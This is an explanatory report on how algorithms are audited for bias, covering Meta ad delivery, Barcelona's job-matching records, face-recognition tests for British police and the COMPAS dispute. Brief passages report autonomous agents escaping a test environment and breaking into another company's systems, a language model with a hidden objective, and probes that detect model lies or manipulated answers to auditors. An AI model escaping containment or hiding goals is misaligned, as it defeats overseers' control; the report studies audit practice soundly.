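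The system had less effect on advertisements labeled as jobs or credit, to which Meta had voluntarily extended it. When the researchers labeled the hair-product advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black, compared with 55–60% under the job and credit labels and 60–65% with no label.

Some of the evidence is indirect because only Meta knows the exact target mix for each advertisement. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the copies that ran with the system on. This assumes that the system works, which is partly what they were testing. The estimate is still informative, because advertisements for golf and for a hair product ended up with similar audiences when the researchers had expected them to attract different ones. The cost result does not depend on the estimate. However, the two copies in each pair went to different random samples of people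 so that they would not compete with each other, and competition from other advertisers may have differed between the samples. Because Meta reports neither the bids nor the system's changes to them, an outsider also cannot trace how any particular cost arose.

The consultancy Guidehouse is the official reviewer of Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Every four months Guidehouse receives totals from Meta, recalculates the variance and compares it with the agreed targets. It has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test advertisements and receives no figures on cost. It can therefore check Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the underlying counts.

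Even with accurate counts, Meta could satisfy the settlement without doing much good. The targets are based on views, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. For race, Meta must keep variance below 10% for 81% of the larger advertisements, and it may choose which 19% to leave out. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views. Imana and colleagues show that the terms would allow Meta to exploit either gap, but they do not show that it does.

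### Records of decisions and outcomes

Records let auditors see what happened to real people, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital's records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) uses records from Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, to examine how the agency matches jobseekers with vacancies. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send a shortlist to the employer. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. An EU research project funded the audit and limited it to bias and fairness, and the agency cooperated.

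The data consisted of about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each showing how far one candidate got in the selection process for one vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even, but the system would still have passed an audit of total selection rates, and Galdón-Clavell argues that New York City's hiring audit law requires little more than that.

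| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. European and Spanish law set no such figure. The salary rows must omit many records, because men's shortlisting rate was 11.9% overall but below 10% in every salary band.

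Some industries had wider gaps. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points between matching and shortlisting. Women were also matched to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men were, by €1,147 on average, and women's figure was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. About 10 of the 285 records for non-binary candidates led to shortlisting, a much lower rate than men's, but there were too few cases to estimate it precisely.

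These gaps did not show up in the hiring total. Later decisions may have offset them, or the total may be unreliable because the agency does not systematically collect what employers decide after they receive a shortlist.

The records also cannot show whether the women and men were equally suitable, because they contain nothing about qualifications, skills or experience. Gender is missing from 24% of them. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work, since staff choose the matches. But her chart of salaries refers to the "role applied to", which leaves some doubt about how much choice candidates had. A few figures are hard to use. For example, the paper gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and says that 0.077% of it reached employers, which would be about a fifth of one candidate.

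The table also combines five different years. In 2017, men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's, and by 2022 the gap was below 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more candidates were competing for each vacancy. The pooled ratios are therefore a poor guide to how the agency was treating women by 2022.

### Source code and training data

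The Barcelona records show unequal results but not the computation behind them. The Northeastern University team could examine the computation directly when it audited pymetrics, which cooperated with the audit and paid for it.

Code is good evidence of whether software carries out a fairness check as advertised. An outside tester could submit thousands of invented applications, find no disparity, and still not know whether the company runs the check on every model it builds. Someone who reads the code can follow the check step by step and look for ways around it.

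The scope was narrow because the audit started from the company's own claim. Software can perform a fairness check exactly as described even if the check is too weak. The code does not show how employers use the scores or what happens to the applicants they reject. An auditor in this position also depends on the company to provide an accurate copy of the code in use and representative data.

In machine learning, source code describes how the computer derives a rule from examples, but the rule itself is a large set of numbers, called weights, that are hard to interpret by reading them. Training data can help because it shows who is in the examples and what label the model learned to predict. In the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the label was cost, which explained much of the program's racial bias.

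Access to weights and training data can also reveal behaviour that auditors miss when they only question the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only the developer interface did not.

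### The whole decision process

In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell also traced each vacancy through the organisation. The employer submits it, and the agency assigns it to a member of staff, who turns the requirements into search terms. TalentClue searches its database and returns a set of profiles. The staff member shortlists some of them, and the employer makes the final choice. Bias could enter at any of these points, including before the software runs, for example through an unnecessary requirement in the job description.

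The auditor followed the whole process and found that the agency could check little of it. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. The agency also kept no record of the search terms, the candidates left out of the search results, or why staff rejected the profiles they saw. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how it ranks candidates, and it disclosed no fairness tests of its own to either.

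People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, yet the data contains no candidates in that age group. They may never have registered, staff or employers may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but the audit could not establish which was correct. The same is true of the gender gaps, which may come from the mix of candidates, TalentClue or the staff.

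In this audit, Galdón-Clavell could see how candidates fared over five years but could not tell whether the software was responsible. Logs of searches and rejections would have helped her more than another five years of outcomes. The Northeastern team that audited pymetrics could establish what the software did, but not how applicants fared in the end.

### Is querying from outside enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which lets them see only a system's inputs and outputs. As Galdón-Clavell summarises the argument, they also need "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how an organisation develops and uses it. Companies object that this would expose trade secrets and personal data. The worry has some basis, since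 researchers have extracted training data and copied characteristics of models using only a developer interface.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an audit, compared with more data or computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor in place of a human. They then varied the probe's access to the target model, the number of queries it received and its size, which stood in for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the model's numerical scores and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, funded the study.

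The probe's first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15, and an estimate of 0.12 has an error of 0.03. The second task was to detect manipulation, in which a developer receives one query but reports the model's answer to a different one. The third was to classify whether a language model's reply was a lie. The study scored the last two tasks by AUROC.

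| Task | Models audited | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts error by 0.04–0.10, given a moderately large probe | Cuts error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Adds about 0.19 to AUROC | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC; later ones 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

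For fairness gaps, data and computing power mattered more than access. This is expected because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see from outside. The auditor's main problem is getting enough outputs to keep sampling error down.

The result has limited generality because the fairness test used small classifiers with five inputs, trained on synthetic data, and the probe had learned from 1,155 similar models whose true gaps were known. A real auditor has no such collection but can average the outputs for each group, which takes almost no computing power, so part of the benefit of a larger probe may come from the experiment's design. The study also measured differences in predictions, not in errors. To count errors, an auditor also needs the right answers, which more queries do not supply.

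In the manipulation test, the probe did no better than guessing (0.50) when it had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, however many queries it had and however large it was. So an outsider can estimate a fairness gap with little effort if the answers are honest, but may be unable to tell whether they are. A company that recognised an auditor's queries could answer them differently from other queries.

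Lie detection is the best case for combining more data with more access. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. These scores are for the kinds of lies the probes had trained on. On other kinds, the average with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some of them, more access made the results worse.

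These findings support Casper and colleagues on only some questions. An auditor does not need access to a model's hidden layers to compare how often it approves men and women, but may need it to detect a company that is cheating. The experiments did not test the "outside-the-box" part of the argument, because they did not vary access to documents, training data or staff. The missing search logs in Barcelona are better evidence for that part.

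### Access and independence

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for frontier AI companies. The level indicates how much confidence an audit deserves, and it rises as auditors see more and take less on trust.

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
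- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. The proposal sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates computing power. To protect secrets, the company could show some material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

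Arrangements like these give the company more influence over the auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers today usually grant deep access under private contracts and can affect the timing, scope and publication of the results. They propose standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Some of them work for organisations that assess frontier models, such as METR, so it is reasonable to read the proposal with their positions in mind.

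Auditors with inside access can face tight restrictions, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI in August 2026. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Imana and colleagues, who had no inside access to Meta, chose their own questions and published the data from all their experiments.

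Accepting a company's money or terms does not guarantee good access either, as Guidehouse's position at Meta shows. Auditors can sometimes get detailed evidence from the deployer without the developer's help, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Barcelona Activa could share five years of decisions even though TalentClue kept its ranking method secret. This works only if the deployer is a separate organisation that keeps good records and will share them. Companies that run their own chatbots are both developer and deployer, so an auditor who wants records of many real conversations will usually have to ask the company being audited.

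## How error counts become a finding of disparity

An auditor with enough access can count how many cases from each group went through the system and how many it got wrong. Before concluding from these counts that the system works less well for one group, the auditor must set a threshold, judge whether the gap could be due to chance in who was sampled, and choose which error rate to compare. Any of these decisions can reverse the conclusion.

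British police forces use a program from the German company Cognitec to search the Police National Database for faces. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test of version 5.5, and the results appeared in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* in December 2025. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, was independent of Cognitec, but it belongs to the government, so it was not independent of the state that uses the program.

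### A face search with known answers

An officer submits a picture of an unknown person to the program, which compares it with reference images of known people and returns a list of candidates, the most similar first. Usually more than one officer then looks through the list. The maximum number of candidates (200 in the test) and the similarity threshold are the two settings that control the list.

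The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers so that it would know the right answer for every search. The adults came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s came from the police cadets. The photographs date from 2022, when London's Metropolitan Police needed them to test another company's program. Mansfield reported that test in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). Each volunteer supplied about ten pictures. Some imitated police custody photographs, and the rest were selfies or ordinary phone or camera pictures, taken indoors and out.

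The reference database held about 180,000 real custody photographs of about 116,000 people. It had roughly 30,000 images for each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men, by their own description), plus one custody-style picture of each volunteer. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's own reference picture was in the database, and 3,914 in which it was not. They give two rates:

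- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false negative rate.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return anyone at all above the threshold.

### The threshold changes the verdict

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in the third the program could not process the photograph. Three failures leave almost no room for a difference between groups. But without a threshold the program also returns candidates for people who are not in the database, so all 3,914 searches for such people would count as false positives.

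The table gives both rates at three of the thresholds the laboratory tried. Here a true positive means the right person was one of the top two candidates and scored above the threshold.

| Group | False positives at 0.70 | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.90 | True positives at 0.80 | True positives at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
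| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the program finds nearly everyone it should, but it returns false positives in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.90 the false positives disappear, but the program misses 2.1% of Asian people, 8.7% of White people and 13.1% of Black people it should find. The group with the worst result also changes from Black women to Black men, whom the program misses in 17.0% of searches.

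A false positive can make a suspect of someone in the database who is not the person in the submitted picture, while a miss mostly hinders the investigation. An auditor worried about wrongful suspicion would therefore look first at the false positives at the threshold the police use. The laboratory tested only the software, so its figures do not show how many false candidates the officers would have rejected. They also do not establish the right threshold for police work, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear and close, and a blurred image from a shop camera can produce a different range of scores.

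### A difference or a ratio

Even at one threshold, the size of a disparity depends on whether the auditor subtracts the two rates or divides them. One example is the comparison of false positives for Black and White women as the threshold falls.

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 points | about 100 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 points | 12 |
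| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 points | 4.8 |

If the police lowered the threshold to 0.70, the program would be much fairer as measured by the ratio, but the false positive rate for Black women would rise from 10% to 72%. The program would be less fair as measured by the difference, which is the better guide here because it reflects the extra false positives among Black women.

The ratio of 100 is also very unstable, because its denominator is close to zero. The figure of 0.1% could have been between 0.05% and 0.15% before rounding, which would put the ratio between 66 and 198. A single volunteer probably accounts for all the errors in the White rate. The laboratory gives that rate as 0.04% with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.04 percentage points, and the two figures coincide when all the errors in a sample come from one person. White men had no errors, so that person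 was presumably a woman. If so, the White rate would have been zero without her, and the ratio infinite.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard for testing biometric systems, recommends one threshold for all groups and separate error rates for each, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). It does not prescribe a single fairness score. Researchers have proposed several, and *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes some that use the largest difference between groups, some that use ratios and one that borrows the Gini index from the study of income inequality. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that such scores can give conflicting results for the same face recognition model. Readers can calculate any of these scores from the separate error rates, but cannot recover the rates from a score.

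### Sixty women and their photographs

The 9.9% for Black women comes from 60 volunteers. Another 60 Black women would have given a somewhat different figure. The laboratory put the standard error, an estimate of how much such figures typically vary from one sample to the next, at 2.6 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors either side of 9.9% runs from 5% to 15%, and ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate in roughly 95% of such studies. The rate is clearly well above zero, but it could be 6% or 14%.

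The number of searches makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At nearly ten pictures each, the 60 women account for about 586 searches. If every search were an independent trial, the standard error would be

√(0.099 × 0.901 / 586) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points,

less than half the published figure. But ten pictures of one woman are not ten independent trials. If her face closely resembles one in the database, several of her pictures will probably produce the same false match. In an extreme case, six unlucky women whose every photograph failed would produce a rate of 10%, and the auditor would have learned about six people. With a standard error of 2.6 points, the 586 searches carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. To narrow the range, the laboratory would need more women, since further pictures of the same ones would add little.

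The laboratory judged whether a gap between two groups could be due to chance with a t-test, which divides the gap by its standard error. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women (standard error 2.6 points) and 0.4% for Black men (0.3 points). The gap is 9.5 points and its standard error is √(2.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 2.6, so t is about 3.6. If the program had the same false positive rate for both groups, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one sample in a thousand. Statisticians write this as p < 0.001, and by convention call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

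The same volunteers have now taken part in tests of at least four programs, most recently when the National Physical Laboratory (2026) evaluated a live face-recognition system from Corsight. Using the same people makes the programs easier to compare, but if these 60 women are untypical in some way, all the tests share that problem.

### Testing many groups at once

A threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm in one test in 20, on average, when there is no real difference. An auditor who compares sexes, ethnic groups, ages and combinations of them soon runs 20 tests. In the Cognitec evaluation, the laboratory reported 12 main comparisons, six for each of the two rates, with follow-up tests on some of them. If the program had treated everyone alike and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The tests reused the same people, so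 they were not independent and the true figure would differ.

The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here giving a threshold of 0.0042. The laboratory acknowledged the problem but judged a correction unnecessary, noting that stricter thresholds make it easier to miss a real difference. Its main findings would have remained significant after this correction, because the differences between ethnic groups in both rates, and between Black women and Black men in false positives, all had p below 0.001. The age difference in false positives (p = 0.005) would have narrowly missed the threshold.

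The overall difference between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%), at p = 0.025, would too. That difference is hard to interpret anyway, because Black women account for over three-quarters of the women's average, while among Asian volunteers the men had the higher rate. The statement that the program makes more false matches for women is true of this sample but mainly describes Black women. Face++'s errors on darker-skinned people in the Gender Shades audit were similarly concentrated in one group.

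An auditor can also find or avoid a significant result by choosing the threshold. The laboratory tested false positives at 0.80 because the groups visibly differed there. At 0.85, Black women still had the highest rate, 1.2% against 0.2% overall, but the differences were too small for the test to detect. An auditor who tested only at 0.85 could have reported no significant disparity.

### When "not significant" does not mean "equal"

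A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the sample is too small. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's program found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men, a gap of 7.1 points that was not significant (p = 0.051). The gap between White and Black people was smaller, at 4.4 points, but it was significant (p = 0.033) because the groups were larger (168 and 111 people, rather than 60 and 51). The true gap between Black women and Black men could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 14 points.

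The laboratory counts a system as equitable if it meets any one of three conditions: the groups do not differ, the difference is not statistically significant, or the difference does not affect people in practice. The second condition is easier to meet when the test has less statistical power. If the laboratory had recruited a quarter as many Black volunteers and measured the same rates, the standard errors would have doubled. The 9.5-point gap in false positives between Black women and Black men would then have been only 1.8 standard errors, and the comparison would have met the condition.

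Police have already relied on this kind of result. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* says Mansfield's 2023 test found settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* notes that others have disputed the Metropolitan Police's claim that the test showed no statistically significant bias. To support a claim of equality, an auditor would do better to state the largest acceptable gap in advance, then check that the whole range of plausible values for the gap falls within that limit.

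### The replacement program

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). The right person came first in all 3,513 searches. Idemia's scores run on a different scale. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, so at any threshold between them the program made no errors for any group.

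This result is far better than Cognitec's, and it meets the laboratory's strictest condition, that the groups do not differ at all. But the laboratory found the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 in the test scores themselves, so the perfect result describes only the pictures it used to choose the threshold. Finding no errors among 60 women also does not establish that the error rate is zero. If 5% of Black women had faces that the program tends to confuse with someone else's, a sample of 60 would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

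The laboratory also tested the program with the threshold outside the safe range. When it lowered the threshold until 5% of searches produced a false positive, the false-positive rates were 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.2% for White women. A test of all six groups together gave p = 0.068, so the laboratory did not call the variation significant.

The gap between Black and White women was 5.9 points, or about 2.3 standard errors by the published figures, which would be significant if this were the only comparison planned. But six groups form 15 possible pairs, and this pair has the highest and lowest rates. Testing it alone after seeing the results would make a chance difference more likely to look significant. These data are not enough to tell whether Idemia's program is more prone to false matches for Black women. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation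 of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* is more careful than most when it describes settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance".

If there is such a gap, it is much smaller than in the old program. At a threshold where Idemia's overall false positive rate was 2.0%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. Cognitec's program, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women.

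At very high thresholds, where true matches start to fail, Idemia's program found 90.2% of the women and 95.3% of the men among Black volunteers. Cognitec's program, tested on the same faces, had done worse on the men. A disparity found in one program is therefore a poor guide to who will fare worst with another.

### Whose face comes up

So far every group has counted equally, because the laboratory recruited similar numbers from each, but police do not search for equal numbers of Black women and White men. The laboratory therefore reweighted the Cognitec searches to match each group's share of the census population or of police arrests. It then calculated whose pictures would come up as the top candidate when the person sought was not in the database. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.70.

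| Group | Share of false candidates, equal searches | Share of arrests | Share of false candidates, searches following arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69.2% | 29% |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women make up 37% of the false candidates and White men 4%. When the searches match the demographics of arrests, White men become the largest group. When they match the census, White women are the largest group, at 33%, and Black women make up 15%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

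That is correct for the totals, but the reweighted figures still show a large disparity. If 1,000 searches were distributed in proportion to the arrest figures, all for people who are not in the database, about 130 would return a candidate. Only ten searches would be for Black women, yet about 12 Black women would come up as false candidates, some of them in searches for other people. About 690 searches would be for White men, and about 38 White men would come up as false candidates.

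The recalculation also left the reference database unchanged, with equal numbers of images from all six groups. The database's make-up affects the error rates too, as the laboratory acknowledges. If it contained fewer Black women, a search for a Black woman would have fewer faces to confuse with hers. The figures illustrate how much the mix of groups matters, but they do not predict error rates for the Police National Database.

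### Same defendants, opposite conclusions

A larger sample would have settled many of the doubts about the face-search results, but it would not have helped in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. A company called Northpointe developed the program, and American courts used it in decisions such as whether to release someone before trial. Both sides of the dispute used records of the same thousands of people but disagreed about which rate to compare.

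ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains an audit the news organisation published in 2016. Its reporters used a public-records request to obtain the scores of everyone COMPAS had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched these to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and counted a person as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years. They treated scores of 5 and above, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as higher risk.

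| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica compared the program's error rates for Black and White defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher score. Among people who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

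Northpointe compared positive predictive values, the share of defendants with higher scores who went on to reoffend. These were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so a higher score meant about the same thing for both groups, and by this measure the program was fair. Calculated from the counts in the table, the gap is 3.8 points, or about 1.9 standard errors, which is just short of statistical significance. Higher scores were slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

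Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had set the threshold for "higher risk" too low. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that, according to the company's own guide, medium scores attract the interest of supervision agencies. When ProPublica counted only high scores as higher risk, the disparity grew, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as their White counterparts to be in the higher-risk group.

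### Why the two measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that no threshold could have satisfied both sides. The argument uses only the definitions of the rates. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN reoffend and (1 − p)N do not.

1. The program flags a share 1 − FNR of those who reoffend, where FNR is the false negative rate. The correct flags number pN × (1 − FNR).
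2. It also flags a share FPR, the false positive rate, of those who do not. The false flags number (1 − p)N × FPR.
3. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. If PPV is 0.6, for example, there are 0.4/0.6, or two false flags for every three correct ones.
4. The number of false flags in step 2 must equal the number in step 1 multiplied by this ratio. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

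FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups. In the first group, half the people reoffend, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 47%. In the second, 30% reoffend, so the rate is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%. If each group has 1,000 people, the first has 350 correct flags and 233 false ones, and the second has 210 correct and 140 false. The flags are equally reliable in both groups, but the first group's 233 false flags are among 500 people who do not reoffend, and the second group's 140 are among 700.

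A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 20% and keep its PPV at 60%, but only by letting its false negative rate rise to 70%. Or the developer could hold both error rates at 30% in both groups. PPV would then be 70% in the first group and 50% in the second, which Northpointe's measure would show as a bias against the second group. When base rates differ, an imperfect program cannot have equal PPV, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, no matter how much data it uses or where its threshold is set.

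The Broward County figures fit the identity exactly, as they must. For Black defendants, 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 gives 44.9%, and for White defendants, 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 gives 23.5%. The identity explains why there had to be some imbalance, but it does not show that the imbalance had to be this large or go in this direction. It also cannot be used to determine which measure is fair.

### Could the audit correct for base rates?

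ProPublica replied that it had already accounted for the difference in reoffending. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than White ones to receive a higher score. This is evidence that race and score are related for reasons the other variables do not capture. But the model compares people with the same later outcome, as ProPublica's original measure did, with further adjustments. It does not test Northpointe's measure, which is whether people with the same score reoffend equally often.

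ProPublica's other reply used the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a higher score is among people who reoffend than among people who do not. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants. In ProPublica's own table, 59% of White defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants, but ProPublica took the ratios to mean that the White defendants were more likely to reoffend. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and White defendants started with lower odds. If PPV is equal and base rates are not, the likelihood ratios must differ, so comparing them is another way of stating the same conflict and does not resolve it.

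The base rates are doubtful. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had left too many reoffenders in the dataset. Correcting it lowered the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error changed the predictive values, on which Northpointe's defence rested, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because false positive rates are calculated only among people who did not reoffend and false negative rates only among people who did.

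The correction does not solve a deeper problem, which is that a new arrest is only a proxy for a new crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people who commit the same offences, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. Some of the "correct" flags would then be correct only as predictions of arrest, and equal predictive values would be weak evidence of fairness.

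### Which error matters

Which measure to use depends on what happens to the people the program flags. Judges, the program's main customers, want to know how far they can trust a high score, which PPV measures. ProPublica argued that defendants see the matter differently, especially those the program wrongly classed as future criminals.

Chouldechova quantified that harm for a simple policy in which everyone flagged as high risk receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between two groups by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates, even if the predictive values are equal. If being flagged added 12 months in custody, Black defendants who never reoffended would serve on average 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more than their White counterparts.

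When a flag brings help, the harmful error is the false negative. In the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the patients harmed were ill people whose scores were too low. Some American courts also use risk scores to decide who gets support after release, and Chouldechova's calculation does not apply to that use.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use COMPAS to argue that auditors need an agreed specification before they can deliver a verdict. They cite a demonstration in which the same auditing software reported a violation when set to compare false positive rates, but supported Northpointe's claim when set to compare the share of flags that were wrong. An auditor who names the measure in advance and explains the choice can at least show that the result did not determine it. Publishing the four counts for each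 group, as ProPublica did, lets anyone who prefers another measure calculate it.

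## How findings are published and what happens next

Readers could recalculate ProPublica's findings because its reporters explained which defendants they included, what period they covered, and which scores they counted as higher risk. Without such details, readers cannot check a result or tell whether it applies to the system their own hospital or police force uses.

Publication does not guarantee change. Three companies corrected their products within months of the Gender Shades audit, but British officials held back a critical test result for 21 months while the police kept using the program.

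### What a report has to state

At a minimum, an audit report should state:

- the product and its version, and whether the auditor used the public product or a developer interface
- the threshold, and whether deployers use the same one
- the dates of the test, which can be a year or more before the date of publication
- where the cases came from, and where the right answers came from
- how the auditor defined the groups, and who assigned people to them
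- the number of people in each group (as well as the number of tests) and the range of uncertainty around each rate
- which cases the auditor left out, and why
- who commissioned the work, who paid for it, and who could change or block the report
- what the auditor did not examine.

Most of these have already been central to a dispute. Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed about a threshold, and Meta objected to a test of its developer model. Group definitions matter when a reader wants to combine audits. Buolamwini and Gebru classified people by their skin type in photographs, whereas volunteers in the British face-search test described their own ethnicity, so the "darker-skinned women" in the first study and the "Black women" in the second are different groups.

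Exclusions and limits on scope are easy to leave out because they make a study look weaker. In the Barcelona audit, Galdón-Clavell reports that 14.5% of the records had no country of origin. She also says that a preliminary review identified privacy and governance as possible risks, but that the terms of the funding kept her from assessing them. Readers therefore know not to take the lack of privacy findings as evidence that the system has no privacy problems.

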